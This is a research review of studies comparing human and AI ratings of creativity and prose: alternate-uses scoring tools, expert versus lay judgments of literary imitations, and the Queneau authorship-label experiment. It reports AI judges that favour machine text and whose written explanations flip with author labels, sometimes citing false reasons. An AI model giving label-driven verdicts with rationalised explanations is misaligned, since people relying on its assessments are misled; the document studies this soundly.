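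These methods work reasonably well on human ideas. Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, compared them on about 50,000 answers in German. The correlation with human ratings was 0.66 for OCSAI, 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for CLAUS. But people wrote all the answers, so the figures don't show how well the scorers rate ideas from a machine.

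### Eighty-one students and eighty-one chats

Domanti and colleagues took the ideas and human ratings from their earlier study, *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026). In that study, 81 Italian-speaking psychology students said their ideas aloud, and an experimenter transcribed them. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-4o in 81 separate chats. The students produced 1,265 valid ideas, an average of 15.6 each, and GPT-4o produced 3,548, or 43.8 per chat.

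The researchers mixed all 4,813 ideas and sorted them alphabetically for each object. They removed some signs of the chatbot, such as its hyphens and its announcements that time was up. Two trained raters then scored every idea without knowing where it came from.

Finally, the researchers divided the students into a more creative and a less creative half, according to each student's average score. One student in the more creative half suggested using a fork as a bridge for ants in an anthill, while one in the less creative half suggested painting with it. The researchers repeated the split for each automatic scorer, so the halves don't always contain the same students. These are the average scores for the full answers:

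| Scorer | GPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| GPT-4o | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |

The human raters placed GPT-4o between the two groups of students, and all three automatic scorers placed it first. GPT-4o was scoring its own ideas, and OCSAI was scoring those of a related model, so a preference for their own model or model family could explain their results, but it cannot explain the result for CLAUS.

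### A human baseline made mostly of twos

The human ranking is less informative than it looks because 94% of the human ratings were exactly 2. GPT-4o's lead over the less creative students was only 0.03 points and barely significant (*p* = 0.048).

The ranking also depends on how the researchers formed the groups. They used the same ratings to split the students and to compare them with GPT-4o, so any author with a score near the students' median would rank between the two halves. In the less creative half, every student's three best ideas averaged exactly 2.00, so practically none of them had an idea that scored above 2, while everyone in the more creative half had at least one. The more creative students also gave more ideas, 19 on average compared with 12, and so had more chances to produce a good one.

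The human ratings are therefore informative only about unusually good or bad ideas. The two raters' scores agreed closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect), so they seem to have noticed the same exceptions. Unusually high scores were more common among the students' ideas, 13 of which scored 4 or more (about 1 in 97), compared with six of GPT-4o's (about 1 in 590).

The raters' scores provide almost no baseline for ordinary ideas. If GPT-4o's typical idea were slightly more original than a typical student's, both would still have received a 2, and an automatic scorer that correctly gave GPT-4o's idea a higher score would appear biased. Chiang and Lee's story ratings had the reverse problem, because an AI judge gave nearly every story the same score.

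The raters may also have had information that the automatic scorers lacked. They judged how rare each idea was among all the answers, and the alphabetical list would have made repetition easy to see. If dozens of chats suggested turning a shoe into a plant pot, a rater could give the idea a lower score for being common, but an automatic scorer that processes one answer at a time couldn't. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from GPT-4o repeating ideas across chats rather than from a bias toward machine writing.

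OCSAI's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 for the students' ideas, but at only 0.28 for all the ideas together. OCSAI may work less well on machine ideas, but the correlation would also fall because the raters gave nearly all of GPT-4o's ideas the same score.

### Cutting answers to the core idea

The answers printed in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* show why detail might matter. One student suggested using a fork "to comb your hair". GPT-4o suggested an "improvised comb", which it described as useful for fixing hair in an emergency. The idea is the same, but GPT-4o also named the tool and gave a reason to use it. It did this in most of its answers, while the students' transcribed speech was often plainer or clumsier.

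Domanti and colleagues therefore cut every answer to its core idea. For GPT-4o's comb, this would leave only "improvised comb". They also standardised the phrasing of some of the students' answers, changing "as small bag" to "small bag". The three automatic scorers then rated the shortened answers. The change from the scores for the full answers is in brackets.

| Scorer | GPT-4o's ideas | More creative students | Less creative students |
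|---|---|---|---|
| OCSAI | 2.77 (−0.10) | 2.80 (+0.10) | 2.46 (−0.16) |
| CLAUS | 3.02 (−0.29) | 3.10 (+0.01) | 2.95 (−0.01) |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 (−1.43) | 2.78 (−0.29) | 2.04 (−0.33) |

All three now gave the more creative students the highest average, although OCSAI's difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.051). GPT-4o's scores changed the most. It had rated its own full answers well above everyone else's, but it rated its own core ideas about the same as those of the less creative students. This is evidence against GPT-4o strongly preferring its own work, at least when ideas are scored without their descriptions.

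CLAUS provides the clearest evidence about elaboration. Its scores for the students hardly changed, but its scores for GPT-4o fell by 0.29 points, enough to remove GPT-4o's lead over the more creative half of the students.

But the cut can remove part of an idea as well as extra wording. GPT-4o suggested making a shoe into an "improvised musical instrument" by filling it with pebbles or rice, so that it works like a maraca. Without the filling, it isn't clear what the instrument is. A lower score for the short version could be fair, since part of the idea is missing. The students' answers often had no separate label and explanation, so they probably lost less.

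The human raters never scored the shortened ideas, and they too might have given GPT-4o lower scores without the descriptions. Domanti and colleagues say future studies should test whether people also reward elaboration.

### Longer answers from students with ChatGPT

Domanti and colleagues were following up a 2025 result by Tang, Hofreiter and colleagues. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, Tang's team recruited 202 university students in Germany. Some worked in pairs, and others worked alone with Google or ChatGPT. Their tasks included suggesting new uses for a fork and a pair of trousers.

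Trained human judges rated the pairs' ideas as more original than those of students working with ChatGPT, but OCSAI rated the ChatGPT-assisted ideas as more original. The ChatGPT-assisted answers were longer, so Tang and colleagues adjusted the scores for character count. Dolan writes that ChatGPT's advantage then disappeared, while Domanti and colleagues describe it as significantly reduced. On either account, length explains a good part of the disagreement between OCSAI and the human judges.

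This method leaves the answers intact, which avoids the problem of the missing pebbles. But it treats all characters alike, so it can't distinguish a detail that improves an idea from padding. The study also compared human pairs with people using ChatGPT, not with ChatGPT alone, so it offers only indirect evidence about machine-made ideas.

### Why the controls seem to disagree

The idea of scoring only the core came from another 2025 study, by Arora, Thabane and colleagues, which reached a different conclusion. According to Domanti and colleagues, OCSAI still rated the core ideas of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 as more original than students'.

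Much of this conflict may come from how the two teams grouped students. Arora and colleagues compared the models with students in general, while Domanti and colleagues focused on whether GPT-4o beat the more creative half of theirs. The results look different when Domanti's students are treated as one group. The preference gaps below are rough because they weight the two halves equally.

| Scorer | Gap for full answers | Gap for core ideas |
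|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.05 | not measured |
| OCSAI | +0.21 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | +0.29 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.77 | −0.35 |

OCSAI still favoured GPT-4o's core ideas over those of the students as a whole, as it favoured the models in Arora's study. It looks neutral only when the comparison is with the more creative half. The paper's conclusion that the bias disappeared therefore fits CLAUS and GPT-4o much better than OCSAI.

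Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban (2025), in *AI is Misled by GenAI*, used a milder control in a separate study. They collected ideas from seven models and 30 people on a modified version of the task. They reworded the models' answers to be less verbose and more like human answers, keeping the core ideas rather than cutting each answer to a label. They scored the original and reworded answers with OCSAI, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools.

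They reported the results as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The models' original answers scored higher than the human ones by a median *d* of 1.46. After the rewording, the advantage fell to 0.80, so style accounted for about 45% of the original difference.

All four scorers were automatic, so the remaining 0.80 could be bias, real originality or both. Urban and colleagues also found that the models' originality scores varied less than people's, and that this difference shrank only a little after rewording.

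*d* also makes it easier to compare Domanti's results across scorers. The gap was 0.29 points for CLAUS and 0.77 for GPT-4o, but CLAUS's scores were so close together that its gap was about one standard deviation. GPT-4o's scores were much more spread out, so its gap was slightly smaller when measured in standard deviations. Domanti's figures describe individual ideas, so they aren't directly comparable with Urban's if Urban's describe each person's average.

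### When every answer is short

Another way to control elaboration is to limit it from the start. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024) asked four models for uses of five objects, including a fork and a paperclip. They requested five-word answers without adjectives. The same models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored and ranked all 300 answers.

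None of the models favoured its own ideas. This is consistent with Domanti's study, in which GPT-4o gave its own core ideas low scores, and it suggests that own-model preference has little effect on scores when answers are equally brief. The set contained no human ideas, so the experiment couldn't test own-kind preference.

### Agreement about novelty

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found little sign that models and people differ in the importance they give to novelty, which could be another reason for their originality scores to differ. They asked six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, to rate the importance of 26 criteria that people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 as important, including every criterion related to novelty. They mostly rated social and market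 context, such as a product's brand or how fashionable it is, as unimportant. That context matters to people, but it has little to do with new uses for a fork.

A scorer that calls novelty important may still mistake detail for originality. OCSAI and CLAUS could have learned to do this from their training data, if inventive people also tended to explain their ideas more fully. Early automatic methods used word count to predict creativity. In that case, detail would be a useful clue for human answers but a poor one for a chatbot that adds an explanation to nearly everything. GPT-4o had no such training and still gave much higher scores to full answers, so training of this kind can't be the only cause.

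### How much of the preference is a reward for detail?

How much of the apparent bias detail explains depends on the scorer and on how researchers remove the detail. In Domanti's study, cutting it removed all of the preference for GPT-4o's ideas when CLAUS and GPT-4o did the scoring, but only about a third to a half when OCSAI did. In Urban's study, milder rewording removed a little under half of the preference across four tools. Detail and polish plausibly explain about half of the apparent bias on this task, and possibly nearly all of it for some scorers. The higher estimates are less certain because the cut may also have removed good parts of the machine's ideas.

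Detail and polish are also hard to tell apart. The students spoke under time pressure, while GPT-4o produced finished written phrases. A scorer that prefers clear writing to transcribed speech would favour GPT-4o even if both gave the same amount of detail. Shortening the answers would reduce that advantage too.

The rest of the preference isn't necessarily bias, because people sometimes rate machine ideas highly too. In research that PsyPost reported in *Artificial intelligence outperforms the average human in a creative thinking test* (2023), human raters judged chatbots, especially GPT-4, to be more creative than the average participant. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed studies of divergent thinking and found that models beat the average person in most comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations, though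 the best people still did better. The advantage of 0.80 remaining in Urban's study is within that range.

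## Literary prose: professional writers, ordinary readers and AI judges

Few of the people who judged the stories and ideas in these experiments were trained writers. Trained writers' judgments provide the strongest evidence that people prefer human work, at least in literary prose. But even trained writers don't always prefer it, and general readers often don't.

### Imitating fifty authors

For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf, Haruki Murakami and Zadie Smith. Nearly all the writers came from master's programmes in creative writing, such as those at Iowa and Columbia. For each author, a writer received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage. The writer then turned the summary into an excerpt of 200 to 450 words in the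 author's voice. Writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 human excerpts in total.

The researchers produced the machine excerpts in two ways:

- In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers. Each wrote one excerpt per author.
- In the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and cut them into short excerpts. GPT-4o described what happened in each one. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passage that the writers were imitating.

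The same 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people in the US and UK, recruited online. Three experts and five lay readers compared each human excerpt with a machine excerpt, without knowing which was which, and the majority vote decided the winner. When judging style, they also saw the original passage. The table shows how often the machine excerpt won.

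| Judges | Quality, prompted models | Quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | Style, prompted models | Style, fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The experts chose the human excerpt as higher quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models had only a prompt, but in 37.8% after fine-tuning. This drop shows that their preference for human writing didn't come from a fixed loyalty to human authors.

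Chakrabarty and Dhillon's abstract says lay readers consistently preferred AI writing, but their results section reports no clear preference for the prompted excerpts. The 56% result, from 150 pairs, could easily be due to chance. A companion paper by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, provides better evidence, using the same design with 516 general readers, about 20 for each pair. These readers favoured the prompted models on quality but not on style.

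The companion paper reports its results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the machine 70% of the time, the odds are 7/3 for the machine and 3/7 for the human, and the ratio is 5.4. Converting the published ratios back to percentages gives these shares for individual readers' choices on quality:

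| Readers | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

Individual experts thus preferred the human excerpts to the prompted ones by a little under three to one, not by the "six- to eight-fold" margin in the paper. Majority voting in groups of three raised the share favouring the human excerpts to 82.7%, because two experts can outvote the third. General readers leaned only slightly toward the prompted models. The companion paper also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages to the human ones.

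### What experts and lay readers looked for

Judges had to explain their choices. Lay readers often praised an excerpt for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay readers. They more often discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery or a character's motives, with quotations from the excerpts.

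Experts also agreed with each other more than general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement on quality was 0.41 for the prompted excerpts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones. Agreement among the 516 general readers was 0.08 and 0.12. Their average preference is still informative because there were so many of them, but it is a poor guide to what any one reader will like.

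The experts had trained in the same kind of programme as the writers they were judging, and may share a taste that other professionals don't. The fine-tuning result is also based on only 30 machine excerpts, one per author, each compared with three human ones. The comparison was uneven too, because the fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works while the writers received 20 excerpts. The models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better with a prompt alone.

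### Did experts mark down text that looked machine-made?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompting condition, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high Pangram scores, but general readers were not. After fine-tuning, this tendency largely disappeared among experts.

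The finding that experts preferred excerpts with lower Pangram scores mostly repeats the main result. Pangram separated the prompted machine excerpts from the human ones almost perfectly, so its score indicated little beyond who wrote the excerpt. The effect of the score on experts' quality choices converts to an odds ratio of 0.13, the same as the ratio for machine against human authorship. This doesn't show that, among the machine excerpts, experts liked the more detectable ones less.

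The second half has the opposite problem. If Pangram flagged 3% of the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, it flagged about one. Fine-tuning clearly made the text hard to detect, but that left hardly enough detectable text to tell whether experts would still have penalised it.

The researchers also measured three features of style to help explain the penalty. In the prompting condition, clichés accounted for 16.4% of it and all three features together for 25.4%, leaving about three quarters unexplained. After fine-tuning, the share for clichés was 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Clichés are a sign of machine writing, but most writing teachers would also call them bad writing, so fine-tuning probably made the text both better and harder to recognise as AI work.

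### Why studies of fiction conflict

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that studies disagree about AI fiction largely because their readers value different things. They reanalysed five collections with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. These are the results for four of them:

| Human writers | AI writers | Readers | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | Business students | 57.6% |
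| Writing students | 12 models | Literature students | 23.0% |
| The fiction writer Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Literary experts | 13.1% |
| *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Literary experts | 2.2% |

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from these features which of two texts the reader would prefer, then checked which features most influenced the predictions. The readers fell into two groups. For one, mostly lay readers, sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. For the other, mostly experts, the important features included variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional tone.

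But each set of readers judged different texts. The experts compared models with Pron or *New Yorker* authors, while the business students compared a model with average writers. The fall from 57.6% to 2.2% could be due as much to stronger human writers as to more demanding readers. The division of readers into two groups could also partly reflect the texts they saw, because a feature can predict a reader's choices only if it varies among those texts.

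Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by giving experts and lay readers the same pairs. Their results support Marco and colleagues' main claim, since the two groups still disagreed sharply about the prompted excerpts. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the readers of the WritingPrompts stories also saw little difference between human and AI work, and few of those readers were professional writers.

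### Do people prefer human text when they recognise it?

In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could recognise human writing and whether they preferred it, mostly using everyday texts such as news, student essays and answers to questions. The 19 annotators were native speakers of the study's nine languages, and all had research experience with language models. They usually saw two texts and had to pick the one written by a person. They were right 87.6% of the time on average, but accuracy ranged from about 50%, or chance, on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles to 100% on some news.

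Human texts tended to contain more specific names, dates and figures, more local cultural detail and more varied structure. Machine texts were often tidily formatted and formulaic. When the researchers wrote new prompts telling the models to avoid these habits, the annotators' accuracy fell to 72.5%.

Ten annotators also said which texts they preferred in six of the datasets, and chose the human text about half the time. They generally favoured human text in Chinese answers and essays, where they recognised it almost every time. In Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they recognised it less often, they chose machine text at least two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that people have a social or psychological bias toward writing by their peers, but show it only when they can identify that writing.

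The two-thirds figure for the harder datasets is close to no preference. Annotators could choose one human text or either of two machine texts, one from the original prompt and one from the improved prompt, or reject all three. Picking a text at random would mean choosing a machine text two thirds of the time. Overall, annotators chose the human text half the time, which is more than the one third expected by chance.

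Recognition and quality are also hard to separate here. Readers may spot a machine essay because it is shallow or formulaic, and they could dislike it for the same reason. Comparing people who judged the same texts would help, but there is very little such evidence. On Russian news, an annotator who recognised machine text with perfect accuracy favoured human text, while two with medium accuracy favoured machine text.

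### AI judges and literary experts

Models from 2023 couldn't judge literary fiction the way experts did. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote stories from one-sentence summaries of 12 *New Yorker* stories, matching the originals' approximate length. Ten creative writing teachers, literary agents and writers then applied 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending felt earned or the characters were complex. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

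The three models then applied the same tests, and had to list evidence from the story before answering. Their average agreement with the experts' majority verdicts was still between −0.006 and 0.035, almost exactly the level expected by chance.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested newer judges on 4,729 comparisons from five sources. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the "correct" answer in three of those sources; chance is 50%. The last row is for Pangram, which the researchers used as a judge by counting the less machine-like text as better.

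| Judge | Published paragraph or machine imitation | *Art or Artifice?* stories | Machine drafts and edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 56.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 54.9% | 39.2% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 67.4% | 39.8% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 85.4% | 41.4% |
| Pangram | 100.0% | 72.6% | 56.5% |

The most dramatic result is in the first column. The human texts were 280 paragraphs from *New Yorker* fiction by award-winning authors, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each imitated every paragraph. As a judge, GPT-4o preferred the imitation 92.5% of the time. A preference for its own writing can't explain this, because GPT-4o wrote only half of the imitations. Even if it always chose its own, it must have preferred Claude's to the human originals about 85% of the time.

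However, no human readers judged these pairs. The researchers assumed that the published author's paragraph was better, so the 7.5% measures only how often GPT-4o preferred the human text, not how often it agreed with people. Interpreting that preference requires a human baseline. The closest available is the imitation study, in which individual experts chose the prompted models' excerpts about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. GPT-4o chose the machine text 92.5% of the time, far more than either group. The human texts in that study were imitations by trained writers rather than published originals, so the size of the difference is only a rough guide, but GPT-4o probably favoured machine prose much more than either group would have.

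OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, picked the published paragraph 67.7% of the time, so AI judges don't always strongly prefer machine prose. Its improvement may reflect better taste, or it may have recognised some of the paragraphs from its training data. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided that risk with their human judges by not using authors' original passages as competitors. On the *Art or Artifice?* stories, which experts had actually ranked, o3 agreed with the experts 85.4% of the time.

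The last column is in some ways more informative because professional writers ranked the texts, which all began as machine drafts and differed only in how people or models had edited them. All four language models in the table, including o3, did worse than chance, while Pangram did slightly better. AI judges therefore disagree systematically with experts about prose, even when authorship is mostly constant.

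One example in the paper suggests why. A model preferred an imitation of the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux to her own paragraph, calling the imitation "tighter and more focused" and praising its emotional depth. Lay readers in the imitation study often gave similar reasons, but an expert objected to an imitation of Ernaux for over-explaining its characters' feelings.

AI judges may do better with narrower questions. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's scores for novelty predicted which passages both experts and ordinary readers preferred, while its scores for whether expressions worked in context predicted only ordinary readers' preferences. Results are poor and uneven when AI judges are asked a general question about which text is better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that 14 AI judges matched people's writing preferences 53.9% of the time on average, and o3's accuracy ranged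 from 72.0% on poetry to 21.7% on scripts.

### Machine habits or real faults?

Experts might mark down machine prose because they recognise its habits and are tired of them, or because it has faults they would dislike in anybody's work. Only the first would be a bias toward human authors. The fine-tuning result fits both explanations, since training on an author's books removed both the habits and the faults.

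There is fairly good evidence that faults in a story affect how experts judge it. In *Art or Artifice?*, experts guessed that AI had written more than 80% of the GPT stories, but they more often took Claude's stories for the work of amateurs. Looking human didn't help Claude's stories much, since they passed only about as many tests as GPT-4's, although experts ranked them second more often. The experts rated the stories before guessing who wrote them, so a low opinion of a story could have influenced the guess.

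Professional writers also prefer some machine texts to others. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, nine of them ranked three machine-written versions of each of 100 passages: a first draft, a random edit, and an edit chosen by a program trained on experts' revisions. They preferred the chosen edit, with an average rank of 1.58, to the first draft, with 2.26. Loyalty to human authors can't explain this preference, but a dislike of machine habits could, because the edits were meant to remove those habits.

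The experts' comments in *Art or Artifice?* suggest that both explanations are partly right. They complained of characters who disappeared without affecting the plot, which would be a fault in any story, and of words that recurred across stories, such as "inky" and "tendrils". A reader who met "inky darkness" once might not mind it, but an expert who has seen it in several other stories is judging the passage partly by its resemblance to them.

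Asking readers to guess the author wouldn't be enough to separate the explanations, because people may guess "machine" when they dislike a text. Researchers would have to change the habits and the faults independently, or compare readers who differ in how much machine prose they have read. The two explanations predict different results:

| Experiment | If experts dislike machine habits | If experts see real faults |
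|---|---|---|
| Add a few typical but harmless machine phrases to good human passages | Ratings fall | Ratings barely change |
| Remove such phrases from machine stories but keep the weak endings and characters | Ratings rise | Ratings stay low |
| Add human stories with the same weaknesses as the machine ones | Human stories rate higher | Both rate equally low |
| Compare experts who have read a lot of chatbot prose with experts who have read little | Mainly the first group prefers human work | Both groups prefer it |

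The third experiment would need stories by amateurs. *Art or Artifice?* left these out because they were difficult and expensive to collect, and online workers might have used a chatbot to write them.

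## Rewrites of Raymond Queneau: what happens when the author is named

An expert who marks down a passage may be reacting to the prose or to a suspicion about who wrote it. Researchers can measure the effect of the suspicion alone by keeping the text the same and changing the named author. Haverals and Martin (2026) did this in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, with people and models judging the same texts. Both groups favoured whichever text was labelled as human-written, and the models did so more strongly.

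### Thirty versions of a bus journey

The human texts came from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which Queneau tells one dull story in 99 ways. A man with a long neck quarrels with another passenger on a bus, and two hours later a friend advises him to add a button to his overcoat. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a lipogram that avoids the letter *e*. They then gave GPT-4 the plainest version with a one-line instruction for each style, for example to rewrite the story as science fiction. They removed phrases like "Here is the rewritten version" from the output but didn't select the best results.

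The judges were 556 people recruited online and 13 models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. For each style, a judge read a short description and both versions, then chose the one that matched the style better. There were three conditions:

- In the blind condition, the versions were called "A" and "B", and people saw no mention of AI.
- In the truthful condition, the labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".
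- In the swapped condition, each version had the other's label.

Each person judged five styles in one condition. The models judged every style in all three, three times over.

### Choices without labels

In the blind condition, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time and the models chose it 49.4% of the time, which is the opposite of the pattern own-kind preference would produce.

This is weak evidence against own-kind preference in general, because the models may have recognised Queneau's text. *Exercises in Style* is a well-known book that could easily be in their training data, and the models' prompt named Queneau even in the blind condition. Only 8% of the human judges had read it. The judges were also asked about matching a style, so a judge could prefer GPT-4's prose and still find Queneau's version a better example of, say, hesitation.

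The models had strong preferences in individual styles, which happened to balance out to the 49.4% that Haverals and Martin describe as essentially random selection. The models never chose GPT-4's hesitant version, and they chose its logical analysis 95% of the time. People mostly agreed, choosing them 3% and 87% of the time. The two groups disagreed more about GPT-4's haiku, which the models chose 92% of the time and people 57%, and about its telegraphic version, which the models chose 18% of the time and people 56%.

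### What the labels changed

The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | Blind | Truthful labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | +13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |

People chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% of the time when the labels were swapped and it carried Queneau's name. The label effect is the difference, 13.7 percentage points. The passages were the same in both conditions, so their quality doesn't explain the difference. All 13 models had a larger label effect than people did.

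When the labels were swapped, GPT-4's version carried the human label and Queneau's carried the AI one, so the result could come from a bonus for the human label, a penalty for the AI label, or both. The blind condition doesn't separate these explanations, because judges always saw either both labels or neither.

The labels also differed in more than the kind of author. One named a celebrated writer and used the word "written", while the other named a chatbot and used the word "generated". Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the experiment on the models with other labels:

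| Labels | AI version chosen with truthful labels | With swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 29.8% | 64.1% | +34.3 points |
| "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 39.6% | 62.7% | +23.1 points |
| "Written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 41.0% | 60.6% | +19.6 points |

The researchers call these effects comparable in size, but the neutral labels removed about a third of the original effect. Nearly all of the reduction was in the truthful condition. Queneau's name seems to have helped his own text a good deal and GPT-4's hardly at all, perhaps because some models recognised the original and the label confirmed it. The claim that models are 2.5 times as biased as people is based on the original labels. Nobody tested people with the neutral labels, so the ratio for a plain "human" or "AI" label is unknown.

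Labels mattered most when the choice was close. In the seven styles where GPT-4's versions got between 40% and 60% of the models' blind choices, the label effect averaged 52 points. In the five where they got less than 15%, it averaged 9 points, and GPT-4's versions never got more than 23% of the choices even when labelled as Queneau's. These figures are rough because each style had fewer than 40 choices per condition, but the models clearly didn't just follow the label.

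### Fourteen judges, fourteen writers

GPT-4 wrote all the machine texts in the first experiment, so the effect could have been particular to its prose. In a second experiment, Haverals and Martin added GPT-4 to the 13 judges and had all 14 models write a version in every style. Each model then judged every model's versions against Queneau's, which gave 196 combinations of judge and writer and 17,596 valid choices.

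The models chose the machine version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with truthful labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The label effect, the difference between the last two figures, was 25.8 points. It ranged from −6.7 to +70 points across combinations of judge and writer. Among the judges, Cohere's model Command R had the largest average effect, at 54.8 points. Leaving out any one judge or writer changed the overall result by little more than 2 points.

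The experiment is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing. It is weaker evidence about human authors, because every human text was still Queneau's in Wright's translation. A label might have a different effect on an unknown author's work, or on more conventional writing.

### The same word, praised and faulted

The models had to name their choice before explaining it. In 5,846 cases, the same model explained its choice between the same two texts under both truthful and swapped labels, and it chose a different text in 32.5% of these cases. The label effect of 25.8 points implies that about nine in ten of these changes favoured the text labelled as human-written.

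The judges' explanations also changed with the labels. Queneau's science fiction version uses invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". With truthful labels, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the word as a sign of real imagination and called GPT-4's space shuttles superficial. With swapped labels, it called Queneau's vocabulary excessive and GPT-4's realistic. Gemini 2.5 Flash praised a machine-written haiku labelled as human for keeping closer to the 5-7-5 syllable pattern, but that poem had four lines and didn't follow the pattern, while the version labelled as AI followed it.

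To find out how common this was, Haverals and Martin had three other models classify the arguments in each explanation, after two people had tested the categories on 98 pairs. The table shows how often an argument that appeared in both explanations switched to supporting the other text.

| Type of argument | Switched sides |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, spelling and sound | 31.4% |
| Following a formal rule | 30.1% |
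| Fit with the genre | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 25.4% |
| Originality | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

Depending on the type of argument, between 85% and 97% of the switches favoured the text with the human label.

These reversals don't add much evidence that labels bias the choice, because the models had to justify choices they had already made. At least one argument switched sides in 96% of cases where a model chose a different text, compared with only about 1% where it chose the same one. But the reversals are a good reason to distrust an AI judge's explanation as a check on its verdict. A reader who saw only one of Claude's explanations would find a sensible argument about science fiction and no sign that the label had mattered.

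### Liking the prose and marking down the name

The penalty for the AI label is consistent with the experiments in which models favoured unlabelled machine text, because a model can favour a text's style and still mark it down for its stated author. Both effects appear in the results for GPT-4's science fiction version. The models chose it 79% of the time without labels, 46% with its true label and 85% when it was labelled as Queneau's.

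A strong preference for machine prose could also outweigh the effect of a label. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, AI judges chose products with GPT-4's unlabelled descriptions 89% of the time. In the Queneau experiment, truthful labels cut the odds of choosing the machine text by a bit more than half. The same cut would lower 89% to about 78%, so the judges would still usually choose the products GPT-4 described. This is only an illustration, since nobody has tested these labels on those products.

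The two biases can therefore partly cancel out, which makes an AI judge's results hard to interpret when authors are named. A judge that rates labelled human and machine work equally may have two opposing biases of similar size. Hiding the author removes the label's effect but leaves any preference for the prose itself.

### How strongly do people respond to labels?

The bias was 13.7 points in people and 34.3 in models, which suggests that models have a stronger form of a human bias. But other experiments have found much larger effects in people.

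*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) used introductions to Wikipedia articles, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B rephrased the introductions to make them more readable, and wrote their own summaries and arguments. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made 16,200 choices between the human and machine versions.

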